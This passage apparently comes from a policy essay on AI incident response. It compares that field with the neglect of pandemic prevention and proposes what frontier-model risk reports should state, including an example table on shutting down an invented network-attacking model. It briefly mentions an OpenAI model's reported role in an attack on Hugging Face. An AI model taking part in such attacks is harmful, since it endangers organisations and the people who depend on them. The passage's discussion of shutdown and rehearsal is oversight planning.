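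Public health specialists often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments promise money after an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. *Interventions to Reduce Risk for Pathogen Spillover and Early Disease Spread* warned in 2023 that the window for reform before the next crisis was narrow, and noted that prevention programmes depend on government priorities, which change. PREDICT, an American programme that trained local staff and helped laboratories detect new animal viruses, ran from 2009 until 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading around the world. This one example doesn't prove that the pattern always holds.

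Health ministries may neglect prevention, and AI developers may neglect response, because others would have to do that work. Ministries run clinics and laboratories, so they measure how quickly those can detect and treat disease. Other departments usually manage forests and the wildlife trade, where outbreaks might be prevented. AI developers control models, so they measure how well safeguards work.

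California's order could also lose momentum. Newsom signed it when public concern was high, 59 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations that verify AI safety, and until 1 December 2027 for a further set of duties under the new laws. By then California will have a different governor. Fixed deadlines help. A yearly report on how much the state and each developer spent on response would also help, because people could see a cut before the next emergency.

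### What a report should state about response

The Frontier Model Forum advises organisations to write response plans, test how staff alert senior managers, and make contacts at outside agencies before they need them. It also recommends building on the teams and procedures that companies already use for other emergencies. A risk report should show that the company has done this work. The example below is for an invented model that can attack computer networks.

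| Topic | What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a warning | The authorities and likely victims, who calls them, and how quickly | The duty manager calls Cal OES and any company under attack within two hours. We have tested emergency contacts for 40 of the 50 largest hospital groups. |
| What the company can shut down or withdraw | Every place the model runs, how long it takes to stop, who can order it, and what it cannot stop | We can stop the model on our servers in 15 minutes. Two cloud partners need four hours. We cannot stop stolen copies. |
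| What staff rehearsed | The date, scenario, participants, result, and changes made | On Sunday 7 March we rehearsed an attack on a hospital. Shutdown took 52 minutes because only one person could authorise it. Three people now can, and a second rehearsal took 13 minutes. |
| What outsiders must prepare | Which organisations need to act, what they should do, and by when | Hospitals should have offline backups and practise working without their network by 1 January. We expect open-weight models to match this one between January and May. |

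The entry on shutdown should also explain who would be harmed if the model were shut down. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack. That was comparatively simple because the public wasn't using it. If hospitals relied on a model to sort urgent cases, switching it off without notice could hurt patients. The developer should tell such customers in advance to keep another way of doing the work, and should test whether it can disable one dangerous capability without shutting down the whole model.

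Rehearsals should include people outside the company. OpenAI understood its part in the July attack only after it contacted Hugging Face, and an exercise among its own staff would not have tested that step. At least one rehearsal a year should begin without warning at night or on a weekend. A report that lists only successful rehearsals gives little reassurance, because rehearsals that reveal no problems were probably too easy.

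The developer can publish the results but keep phone numbers and network details confidential. Advice for outsiders should be public wherever possible, since a small hospital may have no access to confidential briefings. The developer won't know how each hospital's systems work, but it can describe the type of attack, the most useful defences and the time available. Health and cybersecurity agencies can turn this into detailed instructions. The developer should update its estimate of the time available when new open-weight models appear, because a hospital that has planned for May needs to know if it has only until February.
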